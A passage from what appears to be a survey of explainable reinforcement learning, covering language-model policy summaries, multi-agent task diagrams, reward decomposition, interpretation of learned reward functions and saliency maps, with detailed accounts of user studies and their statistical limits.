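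In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap between ratings and usefulness. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest. Other language models summarized the games in stages and proposed 14 hypotheses about how the agent's play had changed during training. Three developers of the training environment rated these hypotheses higher than those from two other methods and judged them helpful 90% of the time.

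Yan and colleagues then tested whether a hypothesis helped a reader tell which of two game excerpts came from later in training. When the reader was a language model, they count three of the 14 hypotheses as significantly useful, although the three examples in their results have p-values of 0.65 or more. In a study with 32 people, only one of the six hypotheses from summaries improved accuracy. The excerpts were only about 250 tokens (word fragments) long, which put hypotheses about whole games at a disadvantage. Even so, the experts' ratings were poor predictors of which hypotheses would help.

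### Summaries of teams

A summary of a team also has to show which agents work together. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng first build a policy graph for the team from yes/no features, such as whether a robot has found a victim. For three rescue robots, the graph had 63 states and 577 transitions, too many to read.

They therefore summarize only the most probable path from start to finish. Probabilities multiply along a path, so if each step has a length of −log p, where p is the step's probability, the most probable path is the shortest and a standard route-finding algorithm can find it. The summary shows only completed tasks, in a chart with one row per robot. In the example, a drone and a ground robot rescue a victim, two ground robots clear an obstacle, and then the drone puts out a fire.

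The most probable path can still be uncommon. For three robots, it had eight states. If each of the seven steps had a probability of 0.9, the team would follow the whole path in 48% of runs. For five robots, the path had 24 states, and the same calculation gives 9%.

In a study, 116 people answered an average of 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 with an animation of the same path. The chart showed some of the answers more directly, such as which robots had to cooperate on a task.

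This method assumes one joint policy for the team. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, consider robots that each have their own policy, see only their surroundings and have no shared clock. If robot 1 completes task A and then helps with C, while robot 2 completes B and then helps with C, a reader can tell from the records that A and B both came before C, but not which came first.

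Boggess and colleagues represent the order of the robots' tasks in an episode with a Hasse diagram, which has an arrow only where the order is known. Their algorithm goes through each robot's list of tasks, creates a node for each new task, and adds the robot's name if the task already has a node. It draws an arrow from each task to the robot's next one, then removes arrows that a longer route makes redundant. They prove that the diagram preserves every robot's sequence of tasks in that episode.

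The same distinction determines the wording of answers to users' questions. If someone asks when two robots complete task C, the answer might be that task A "must" come first and that task B "may" need to. Unlike a summary that lists one fixed order, this wording shows users where the order is uncertain.

In a study with 20 people, participants correctly answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions using summaries based on these diagrams, compared with 3.1 using a separate policy graph for each robot. Another study, with 21 people, tested the answers to users' questions and found large improvements for all three types of question (effect sizes of 2.2 to 3.0 standard deviations). These comparisons show that representing cooperation and uncertainty helps, but both baselines were adapted from methods for single agents.

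"Must" is also too strong a word for what the recordings show, since a robot may have completed A before C in every recorded run only because A was closer. "May" can be uninformative. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, the method classified all 153 conditions in its answer as uncertain. Different episodes can also produce different diagrams. In the largest rescue task, each of 100 episodes produced a different diagram, so even the "most frequent" one would represent a single run.

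### Agents without a pattern, and rare exceptions

Admoni and colleagues included a random agent to see how the language model would handle behaviour without a clear pattern. In the door-unlocking task, the model correctly described the agent as unstructured.

The result for the random agent in Crafter was less convincing. The summary describes the agent's behaviour as "predictable". Its poor results may be predictable, but each of its actions is as unpredictable as possible. The summary also describes failed attempts at crafting as a lack of "learning from past failures", which implies that the agent was trying to craft something. Yet this summary had the highest precision, at 0.929, so the experts' approval did not rule out such interpretations.

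A true summary can also leave out rare failures. In one task, an agent has to open a red door before a blue one. According to its summary, it "successfully interacts with doors in a structured sequence". This is a fair description of most runs, but the agent fails 12% of the time, or in about six of 50 episodes. Someone deciding whether to rely on the agent would want to know what happens in those six. A count would reveal the failures, as in "opened the doors in the right order in 44 of 50 episodes".

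Admoni and colleagues suggest attaching clips to each claim in future versions. The clips would show what the claim means and that the behaviour occurs. To test whether it occurs consistently, the system would also have to search the recordings for counterexamples.

### Fluent but false

Some invented claims are hard to spot because they describe what a sensible agent would do. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, showed this for explanations of single actions. They programmed simulated rescue robots with different strategies, so they knew the right explanation. One strategy was to clear rubble as soon as the robot saw it, and another was to explore every room first.

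In some situations, both strategies led to the same next move. The researchers gave GPT-4 recorded states and actions from a robot that explored first, and it identified the strategy in none of 20 such cases. Instead, it described the robot as trying to clear rubble and rescue victims. SySLLM also relies on recorded states and actions, but uses many more of them. Newer language models may make fewer mistakes, but if a record fits two strategies equally well, any person or model summarizing it has to guess which one the agent followed.

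Zhang and colleagues reduced the guesswork by training a decision tree to imitate the robot. They gave the language model the rules the tree applied in the current situation instead of the robot's recorded behaviour. This raised the language model's accuracy in identifying the strategy from 0% to 90%, although it named the robot's immediate goal correctly in only 35% of cases. The explanations can also misdescribe the robot where the tree imitates it poorly.

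In a study with 29 people, the odds of correctly predicting the robot's next move were 14 times higher with the tree-based explanations than with those based on recordings, and four times higher than with no explanation. This suggests that the explanations based on recordings made predictions worse. Participants showed no significant preference between the two kinds of explanation. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation didn't fit the robot's strategy but still liked it at least as much as the other. Participants also could not reliably identify invented claims.

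*InterPReT* (2026) uses a language model to write an English description of a policy's structure as a step towards generating the program. Users see this description as the summary, instead of one written after the fact about the agent's behaviour. The description covers which features the policy uses and how it connects them, but training then sets most of the numerical values. Users therefore still need to run the agent, which they can do from any starting position, to find out how it behaves.

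*Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) acknowledges that summaries become harder to check as they become more abstract and fluent. Even a performance score may not help. In a grid world where the agent has to walk through an opening in a strip of lava, the paper supports the claim "jumps gap consistently" with a success rate of 100%, although the agent cannot jump. The wording may be a paraphrase, but the success rate shows only that the agent got across.

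### What "never" and "always" require

A clip can show that an agent did something at least once. A written summary can also include the claim that the agent never does something else, which no collection of clips can show. The evidence required for that claim depends on which situations it covers.

If "the robot never delivers on a low battery" refers only to the recorded runs, a program can check every step. If it also refers to future runs, the number of recordings matters. Suppose an event did not occur in n independent runs. The highest probability per run that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the p for which

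(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 50 runs, p is 5.8%, so an event that happens in one run out of 20 could still be missing from the record. For the five Crafter episodes, p is 45%. Showing that an event happens in fewer than one in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 runs without it. Even then, the result would apply only to runs under the same conditions as the recorded ones.

Verifying a claim about every possible state requires checking every state. Model checking automates this by using a formal model of the environment to compute exactly what a policy can lead to. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) uses these exact results to grade language models' explanations of policies. Earlier studies compared such explanations only with approximate standards, such as the judgements of people or other language models.

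The delivery robot has only eight states, so checking all of them is easy. The check would confirm that the robot always charges when its battery is low, even on a wet floor, although no recording includes a wet floor. But whether "the robot never slips on a wet floor" is true depends on the floor as well as the policy, so a model checker could confirm it only with a correct description of how the robot moves on a wet floor.

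## Reward functions and reward decomposition explained to non-experts

Clips, graphs and written summaries describe what an agent does. Explaining the reward it gains by doing so could help people predict its behaviour in situations that no summary covers. However, "the agent's reward" can mean three different things.

The training reward is the function R(s, a) that the designers chose, such as 10 points for each parcel delivered and −20 for running out of battery. If designers can't write down what they want, they may use a learned reward function, which a program infers from human data such as demonstrations or choices between two runs. The agent's Q-values are its estimates of future reward. They depend on the reward function, but also on the environment, the policy and any errors the agent made in learning.

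*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to play Ms. Pac-Man, with rewards of 1 point for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and 20 to 160 for a ghost. The agent concentrated on ordinary pills because the maze contains so many of them, although someone who knew only the point values might expect it to hunt ghosts.

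### Splitting a Q-value into named parts

A Q-value is a single number, so it shows how much an agent prefers an action but not why. Many training rewards are sums of parts that mean something to people. The reward for one agent that played the video game Dota 2 had more than ten, including kills and deaths. Erwig, Fern and colleagues (2018) used such parts to explain the choices of programs that learn some of their own decisions. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, developed the idea for reinforcement learning agents in general. If C is the set of parts, then

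R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a) and Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summed over every part c in C

The agent learns a separate Q-value for each part and picks the action with the highest total. A bar chart can then show the parts for each action. To explain why the agent prefers action a₁ to a₂, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract one set of bars from the other:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Suppose the delivery robot's reward has three parts: points for deliveries, a penalty for lateness and a penalty for letting the battery run out. When the robot has a low battery and a parcel on board, its Q-values of 6 for charging and −10 for delivering might split into these parts as follows.

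| Part | Charge | Deliver | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 9 | 6 | +3 |
| Lateness | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Running flat | −1 | −16 | +15 |
| Total | 6 | −10 | +16 |

Such a table becomes hard to read with ten or more parts, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation. It starts with the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages combined. In this example, the only disadvantage of charging is 2 points of lateness. Either advantage would outweigh it, and the rule for ties picks the larger one, avoiding running flat. The explanation then adds just enough disadvantages to show why every advantage in the set is needed, in this case lateness. The full explanation is that the robot charges to avoid running flat, even though the parcel will be late.

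In practice, one part of the reward can also account for most of the difference between two actions. In an example from the Atari game Gopher, *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares moving left with moving left while firing. Moving left has an advantage of 0.396 in the part of the reward that concerns the gopher and a disadvantage of 0.047 in the part that concerns the ground.

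Saulières classifies reward decomposition as a way to explain single actions, so a viewer still needs a selection of states to learn about the whole policy. The bars also don't show when rewards are expected. Because of discounting, the same bar could stand for a small reward soon or a larger one later. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) points out this limitation and splits expected reward by time instead of by type.

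### What the bars measure

A Q-value for one part has to assume something about what the agent will do next. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three learning methods that make different assumptions:

- Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA) assumes that the agent will go on to maximise that part alone.
- Decomposed SARSA assumes that the agent will keep acting as it did in training, including the random actions it took to explore.
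- Decomposed Q-learning assumes that the agent will always take the action with the highest total.

Only the last assumption describes what a trained agent normally does. If a⁺ is the action with the highest total in the new state s′, the update for each part is

Q_c(s, a) ← Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺) − Q_c(s, a)]

Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that this method converges to the correct value for every part when the agent stores its values in a table. The proof does not cover neural networks.

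HRA went wrong in a small grid world with treasure, gold, cliffs and a monster. From the square just below the treasure, the agent kept walking into a wall until time ran out. The bars showed that moving up would collect the treasure and end the game, whereas after any other move the agent expected to get both the treasure and some gold. It expected both because the estimate for each item assumed that the agent would later pursue only that item.

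In Lunar Lander, an HRA agent let the spacecraft crash without firing its engine. The bars indicated that it was avoiding penalties for fuel, speed and tilting. Agents trained with the other two methods landed safely, but the bars showed that their choices near the landing pad depended almost entirely on shaping rewards. Designers add these rewards to guide learning, for example by giving points for getting closer to the pad. The reward for landing and the penalty for crashing hardly mattered. This doesn't prove that the agents had learned the wrong goal, since some kinds of shaping leave the best policy unchanged.

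Juozapaitis and colleagues also noticed positive estimates for parts of the reward that could only be penalties, and traced them to the algorithm that trained the network. A single Q-value would have hidden this error. But these are case studies by researchers looking for faults in their own agents, and people without that training may not read the charts as well.

### An experiment with 124 non-experts

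In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course and were not studying computer science. A longer account, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), adds measurements of mental effort.

The agent controlled a tank surrounded by four areas and had to attack something in one of them. It gained points for harming enemies and lost points for harm to itself or its friends. For each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the target and then saw what the agent did. One group saw nothing more, another also saw saliency maps, a third saw reward bars with six parts, and a fourth saw both. Because the explanation came after the prediction, participants could use it only for later decisions.

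At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored their descriptions. Only the group that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen reward bars did better than people who hadn't (p = 0.012). The evidence for saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

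The scoring may have favoured participants who saw reward bars. A quarter of the basic marks were for saying that the agent tries to maximise its score, and 36 of the 46 people who said so had seen the bars. The tutorial had described the bars to them as "the AI's prediction for the score it will receive in the future", so they may have learned that the agent tries to maximise its score from the tutorial alone.

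Reward bars helped some people find a flaw. The agent predicted heavy penalties for harming friends even when it was attacking an enemy. Anderson and colleagues called this "paranoia" and traced it to decomposed SARSA. During training, the agent had sometimes attacked friends at random, and its estimates still accounted for such accidents after the random actions had stopped. Eight of the roughly 60 participants who saw reward bars noticed the flaw, and no one without the bars did.

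Neither explanation made people reliably better at predicting the agent, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. The reward bars seemed to help when enemy tanks were present. The agent ignored a tank unless it was the only enemy, and both groups with reward bars predicted this better than the groups without them. They may have inferred it from the bars, since none of the six parts of the reward was for tanks. At another decision, everyone who had seen only reward bars predicted wrongly, perhaps because they overlooked how the agent's own health affected its choice.

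At three of the 14 decisions, the people with both explanations were the least accurate and those with neither were the most accurate. Anderson and colleagues suspect that the explanations overloaded people, since some participants tried to take everything into account while people without explanations used simpler rules. With four groups, though, chance alone would produce about one such result in 14 decisions.

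The evidence on effort is clearer. People with reward bars reported higher mental demand than those with only saliency maps (p = 0.007). The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. They also took longer than the extra time for each explanation on its own would suggest, but they had up to four times as many saliency maps as the group that saw only maps. Anderson and colleagues suggest offering explanations on demand, because at four of the decisions at least 75% of people with no explanation were right.

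### Reward bars with a policy summary

Septon and colleagues tested reward bars and policy summaries separately and together. Participants saw states chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS, which selects important moments, or at random from the agent's runs, so common states appeared most often. Half of the groups also saw reward bars. The researchers analysed answers from 127 people who judged agents driving on a simulated motorway and 159 who judged Ms. Pac-Man agents.

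The agents differed in how much reward they received for each part of the task. One driving agent, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the rightmost lane. Participants had to say which of two parts an agent preferred, or that it was indifferent between them.

Reward bars improved accuracy in both games, whether the researchers chose states with HIGHLIGHTS or at random (p < 0.02 on the motorway and p < 0.001 in Ms. Pac-Man). Without the bars, HIGHLIGHTS led to more accurate answers than random selection in Ms. Pac-Man (p = 0.002) but not on the motorway. With the bars, HIGHLIGHTS made no significant difference overall in either game, though Septon and colleagues report that it helped in two cases where the agent's preferences differed only slightly. The table shows the share of correct answers.

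| Close case | Random states | HIGHLIGHTS | Random states and bars | HIGHLIGHTS and bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver prefers speed to changing lanes | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Pac-Man prefers ghosts to ordinary pills | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.31 |

For the driver, the bars account for most of the gain, and the confidence intervals of the two groups with bars overlap. For Pac-Man, the choice of states mattered more than the bars, but even the best groups did no better than guessing among the three possible answers.

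The study gives good evidence that people can read an agent's preferences from reward bars. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favored the bars, because the questions were about the same parts of the reward that the bars displayed. They did not ask people to predict actions. The groups with bars also saw still images while the others watched short videos, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the bars. Participants who did better with the bars were no more confident or satisfied than those who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos.

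The agents used HRA, which gave misleading values in the work of Juozapaitis and colleagues. An HRA agent chooses its actions by adding up these values, so the bars show what determines its choice, but they may overstate the reward it will go on to receive. The bar for ghosts shows the reward expected if Pac-Man hunts ghosts from then on, even if the agent will go back to eating pills.

### Telling people the whole reward function

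Explaining the reward function does not require selecting states. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Sanneman and Shah distinguish explanations that describe features and their weights from explanations that show the behaviour a reward produces, as in the earlier teaching examples. They are interested in people who teach robots, because a teacher who can see the gaps in a robot's understanding can concentrate on them.

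*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a wide range of explanations in experiments with people. Rewards with more features were harder to understand and increased people's workload. Giving people the reward information directly worked well for both simple and complex rewards, but complete or nearly complete information also increased the workload. Abstractions of the reward were the next most effective and reduced the workload when rewards were complex. For a delivery robot, an abstraction might be "it puts avoiding breakdowns before speed" instead of a list of twelve weights.

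These results favour stating the reward directly over showing examples from which people must infer it. But this requires a reward that someone can write down, and a learned reward function is often a neural network, which has no list of features and weights to report.

### Looking inside learned rewards

If an agent trained on a learned reward fails, its behaviour alone may not show whether the reward was wrong or the training failed. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, therefore examined the reward functions directly. They trained neural networks to reproduce known rewards from recordings of expert play, which should be easier than learning from inconsistent human judgements.

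In one grid world, the true reward was 1 when the agent reached a goal square and 0 otherwise. The reward network's output matched this closely on ordinary runs. Saliency maps suggested that the network was using the wrong information, so the researchers tested it on hand-edited images. When they removed the goal, the output was close to 1, as if the agent had reached it. When they added many goals, the output was negative, even though the agent had reached one. The network had learned to penalise visible goals, which worked on ordinary runs because the agent covers the goal when it reaches it.

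Even so, agents trained with this reward did almost as well as agents trained with the true one, including in a new version of the grid with two goals. Michaud and colleagues note that this reward would fail badly if some object made all the goals disappear, because the agent would head for that object.

Similarly, in Atari games, a reasonable-looking saliency map was a poor guide to how well an agent would do. The learned reward depended mostly on the score display in Seaquest, but mostly on the ball in Breakout, which seems much more sensible. After the score display was removed, the Seaquest reward became noisy while the Breakout reward stayed accurate. Yet agents trained on the learned rewards in these altered games reached 58% of the score achieved with the true reward in Seaquest and only 35% in Breakout.

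Michaud and colleagues explain that existing methods treat every change in a reward function's output as important. Multiplying all rewards by a large positive number does not change the best policy, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states could change it completely.

### Simplifying a reward without changing the best policy

Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, make use of the fact that many different rewards lead to the same best policy. Given a reward r(s, a, s′), they look for a simpler one of the form

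r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ, the potential, assigns a number to each state. This is called potential shaping. Suppose the delivery robot is three squares from a door, Φ is minus the distance to the door, and γ is 1. The robot gains a point for every step towards the door and loses one for every step away. Any route to the door adds three points in total, because each detour costs as much as it earns. The extra points therefore can't change which route is best, but they can make the reward much harder to read.

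Jenner and Gleave train a network to find the potential that makes the reward as simple as possible. They count a reward as simple either when most of its values are close to zero or when it changes little from one step to the next. When they hid a simple grid-world reward under complicated shaping, the method recovered a reward close to the original.

Simplification worked less well on learned rewards. In the grid worlds, rewards learned from demonstrations or comparisons remained hard to understand. In Mountain Car, the simplified rewards were clearer but still noisy. Jenner and Gleave argue that the remaining noise probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards, which would make it useful to an auditor. Their evidence consists of plots, so it doesn't show whether non-experts would understand the simplified rewards.

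A simplified reward shown to people may have the same best policy as the original but be easier or harder to learn from, so agents trained on the two may behave differently. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) instead explains a learned reward by contrasting runs of behaviour.

### Robots that name what they are unsure of

Two papers from 2026 have the robot explain only the gaps in its learned reward. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person shows a robot arm how to carry a cup. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes the laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the laptop is unimportant or the person was busy with the cup. Merker and colleagues model the probability of a demonstration τ as

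P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

Here φᵢ measures a feature such as distance to the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. If βᵢ is zero, every value of θᵢ fits the demonstrations equally well.

The robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person had been attending to them. A language model helps filter out features irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the uncertain features, for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people who received these explanations gave more informative demonstrations than people who received no guidance or just watched the robot.

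Someone who struggled to demonstrate a task once may struggle again, so in *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot shows the person two possible movements and asks which is better. It keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards its beliefs about the neglected ones, and chooses questions to fill those gaps. It also tells the person which features to focus on. In simulation, adjusting its beliefs this way improved on the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, adjusting the beliefs and telling people what to focus on each helped the robot recover the person's reward, and each made the other more effective.

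These studies measured what the robot learned about people's preferences, so they don't show that people came to understand the robot's reward or could predict its behaviour. The method also assumes that people who are told to focus on certain features ignore all the others when they answer. The robot can name only features already on its list.

### Can people predict behaviour from a reward?

Michaud and colleagues argue that rewards may be easier to understand than policies, especially as agents become more capable. They borrow an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict the turns but knows where the drive will end. Similarly, knowing an agent's reward can help a person predict the outcome without predicting each action, but only if the agent is good at maximising the reward,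 the person can work out what a good maximiser would do, and the names of the reward's parts mean what the person thinks they mean.

Agents often maximise their reward badly. The HRA lander crashed despite a 100-point penalty for crashing, and someone who knew only the reward would have predicted a landing. An agent can also do well in training and then competently pursue a different goal in new situations, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Showing people the agent's Q-values solves part of this problem, because those values determine its choices. The bars showing the lander's Q-values explained why it left the engine off. But such bars can't reveal a danger that the agent never encountered in training, such as the wet floor in the delivery robot example.

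It can also be too hard to work out which actions would earn the most reward, even for someone who knows every weight. In Sanneman and Shah's later experiments, people understood a reward less well when it had more features. A defender of the argument could reply that people often need to know only the outcome, like the visitor on the way to the airport. But knowing the outcome is little help to someone who has to take over from a car before it makes a dangerous turn. Outcomes are also harder to predict when a reward has several parts, as the Pac-Man agent's preference for one-point pills shows.

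Designers choose the names of a reward's parts, and a label such as "safety" might stand for a formula that measures only the distance to the nearest car. Septon and colleagues suggest asking users which parts they would find meaningful and building the reward from those. That isn't possible when a network has already learned the reward, and any name for a learned reward is an outsider's interpretation. For example, "points scored" would have been a natural name for the learned reward in Seaquest and would have fitted the training data well, but it would have given people no reason to expect the reward to become unreliable once the score display was gone.

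## Adding saliency maps to a strategy summary

Reward bars work only for agents whose reward has named parts. An alternative for agents that take images as input is a saliency map, an overlay that marks the parts of the image that most influenced a decision. Adding these maps to the clips in a policy summary could show viewers what the agent was responding to as well as what it did.

### How to make a saliency map

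The simplest method is occlusion. A program covers a small square of the screen, feeds the altered image s′ to the agent, and records how far the Q-value of the agent's original action falls:

S = Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)

It repeats this with the square in every position and colours each part of the screen by its score. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred small circles instead of covering squares, and counted the change in the network's output for every action. Applied to Q-values, their score is

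S = ½ Σₐ [Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)]²

The two scores can highlight different features. When the delivery robot has a low battery and a parcel on board, it charges, and charging has a Q-value of 6. Removing the parcel lowers this value to 4, so the parcel's occlusion score is 2. Changing the battery reading to full raises the value to 7.9, so the battery's score is −1.9. A map of these scores would mark the parcel, although the robot would charge with or without it and only the low battery stops it from delivering. With the second formula, the battery scores about eleven times as much as the parcel, mainly because a full battery changes delivering from a terrible action to the best one. A Q-value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is, and a map can highlight features that affect either.

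Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards through the network instead. It treats the Q-value of the chosen action as an amount of "relevance" and divides it among the neurons of the layer before, then the layer before that, until it reaches the pixels. In a common version, neuron j receives

Rⱼ = Σₖ (zⱼₖ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ) Rₖ

where zⱼₖ is neuron j's contribution to neuron k in the next layer, or zero if that contribution is negative. If a neuron with a relevance of 10 received contributions of 3, 1 and −2, it passes back 7.5, 2.5 and 0.

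All these methods show only which parts of an image mattered most to a particular output. They don't show why those parts mattered or what the agent would have done if they had been different.

### What a map could add to a clip

Suppose a clip shows Pac-Man turning away from a corridor that contains a ghost and a few pills. The viewer can't tell from the clip whether the ghost caused the turn, but a saliency map might help. The summary selects the decisions for the maps to explain.

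Early evidence suggested that saliency maps could help people spot an agent's flaws. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students two agents playing Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. One agent had learned to rely on "hint pixels" that the researchers had added to the screen. After watching ordinary videos, 67.7% of the students thought this agent was mainly using the ball, but after watching the same videos with saliency maps, 67.7% identified the hint pixels. This flaw was easy to spot, though, because the hint pixels were a visible patch in a part of the screen that should have been irrelevant to the game.

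### A study of clips and maps together

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested the combination with three agents that played the Atari version of Ms. Pac-Man:

- The regular agent's reward was based on the ordinary game score.
- The power pill agent earned a reward only for eating power pills.
- The fear-ghosts agent had the ordinary reward plus a penalty of 100 for being caught by a ghost.

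The researchers recorded 10,000 steps of each agent's play. They selected five moments, either at random or with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which picks important and varied states, and showed the ten steps before and after each one. Half of the groups also saw a green overlay made with a version of LRP. This version follows only the strongest contributions through the image-processing layers, which keeps the highlighted areas small.

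The study had 133 online participants in four groups. For each agent, they picked up to three objects that mattered most to its strategy and described the strategy in their own words. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose one to play on their behalf, with a bonus for picking the agent that scored more points. The researchers excluded five people from the first task and eleven from the second because they had not watched the videos properly.

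| Measure | Random clips | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | Random clips and maps | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for picking objects | 1.50 | 2.50 | 0.73 | 2.55 |
| Better agent chosen | 54% | 70% | 65% | 71% |
| Satisfaction after first task (1–5) | 3.17 | 3.63 | 3.12 | 3.52 |

Choosing clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved the object scores both without saliency maps (p = 0.008) and with them (p < 0.001), and people were more satisfied with these clips after that task. It also helped them choose the better agent when there were no maps (p = 0.014), but the difference was not significant with maps (p = 0.180).

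The maps had no significant benefit on any measure, but Huber and colleagues point to two encouraging trends. With random clips, maps raised the share of correct choices between agents from 54% to 65% (p = 0.062). With HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, they raised the score for written descriptions from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088). However, these tests could detect only improvements. A test that could also detect harm would roughly double both p-values, and would give a p-value of about 0.07 for the fall in object scores when maps accompanied random clips. The evidence that maps did harm is therefore at least as strong as the evidence that they helped.

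The better descriptions came mostly from people noticing that the agents responded to the area around Pac-Man. The researchers had decided in advance to count this as correct, and the overlay showed it directly. The result suggests that some people could read the maps, but not that they understood the agents' goals any better. The help in identifying goals came from the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips.

Viewers also had to follow Pac-Man, the ghosts and a moving green overlay at the same time. The researchers tried to make this easier by smoothing the changes between maps and letting people pause the video. Even so, participants mentioned the overlay in fewer than a third of their justifications, and one wrote that it "needed to be bigger or more prominent". In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its highlights covered many areas, when it had not yet learned which information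 mattered. People with AI experience seemed to benefit more from the maps, but each group included only four or five of them.

### Does the map depend on what the network learned?

A saliency map can look sensible without showing what the network's output depends on. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a basic check for saliency maps of image classifiers. Researchers replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output backwards, and make a new map each time. If the map barely changes, it can't be showing what those layers had learned.

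The maps in the Pac-Man study only partly passed this check. They depended on the learned weights overall, but too little on the final layers, where the network compares actions. A map for "left" could therefore look much like a map for "right", which limits what the study can show about better maps.

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) applied the same check to five methods that alter the image, using agents for four Atari games. The maps from Greydanus and colleagues' blur method depended little on the output layer. Covering the circles in black instead of blurring them made no real difference, but scoring only the chosen action made the maps much more sensitive to that layer.

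They also tested whether the highlighted pixels affected the decision. They started with a completely hidden screen and uncovered about 1.2% of it at a time, beginning with the pixels the map ranked highest. With a good map, the agent's output for its original action should recover quickly. No method did well in every version of the test. In Pac-Man, occlusion scored 3.08 against 0.53 for random maps when the hidden pixels were black, but 0.54 against 0.85 when they were random noise. Occlusion was best at finding what affected the value of the situation, while a method called SARFA was best at finding what affected the choice of action.

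These test results therefore depend on how the researchers hide pixels as well as on the maps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes the same problem in medical imaging, where scores also vary with the size of the hidden areas.

Saliency maps are hard to check because nobody knows a network's true reasons independently of such methods. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, therefore rebuilt the Atari console in a form that gradient-based explanation methods can analyse. Their version exactly reproduces the memory and screens of 64 games, and every step of its operation is known, so researchers can check whether a method correctly traces, say, a joystick movement to a change on the screen. A method that fails this test would be hard to trust on an agent, but one that passes could still fail on a neural network, which works differently from a console.

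### From a highlight to a cause

Even when a map passes these checks, viewers may read an unsupported explanation into it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations by changing the games. In Breakout, agents often open a tunnel through the bricks, and a bright highlight on the tunnel suggests that the agent has learned to aim for it. If so, moving the tunnel should move the highlight with it. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the strength of the highlight varied with the tunnel's position.

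In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the map consistently highlighted the score display. The researchers froze the score, reset it, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. These changes harmed the agent's play to different degrees, yet the highlight on the score followed almost the same pattern as in normal play. The map correctly marked the score as important, but it gave little indication of how the agent used it. The third explanation was that the agent watched for nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to light up on the map as they approached. Measurements showed almost no relationship between an enemy's distance from the agent and its brightness on the map.

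Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations, which researchers then need to test. Someone watching a summary usually can't alter the game, so they can't test whether a highlighted object caused the action.

### More selective maps

Several designs try to make saliency maps easier to interpret. *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) generates maps by hiding whole objects instead of patches of pixels. Participants could match these maps to scenes from a Pac-Man game, but the maps did not clearly help them predict the agent's next move.

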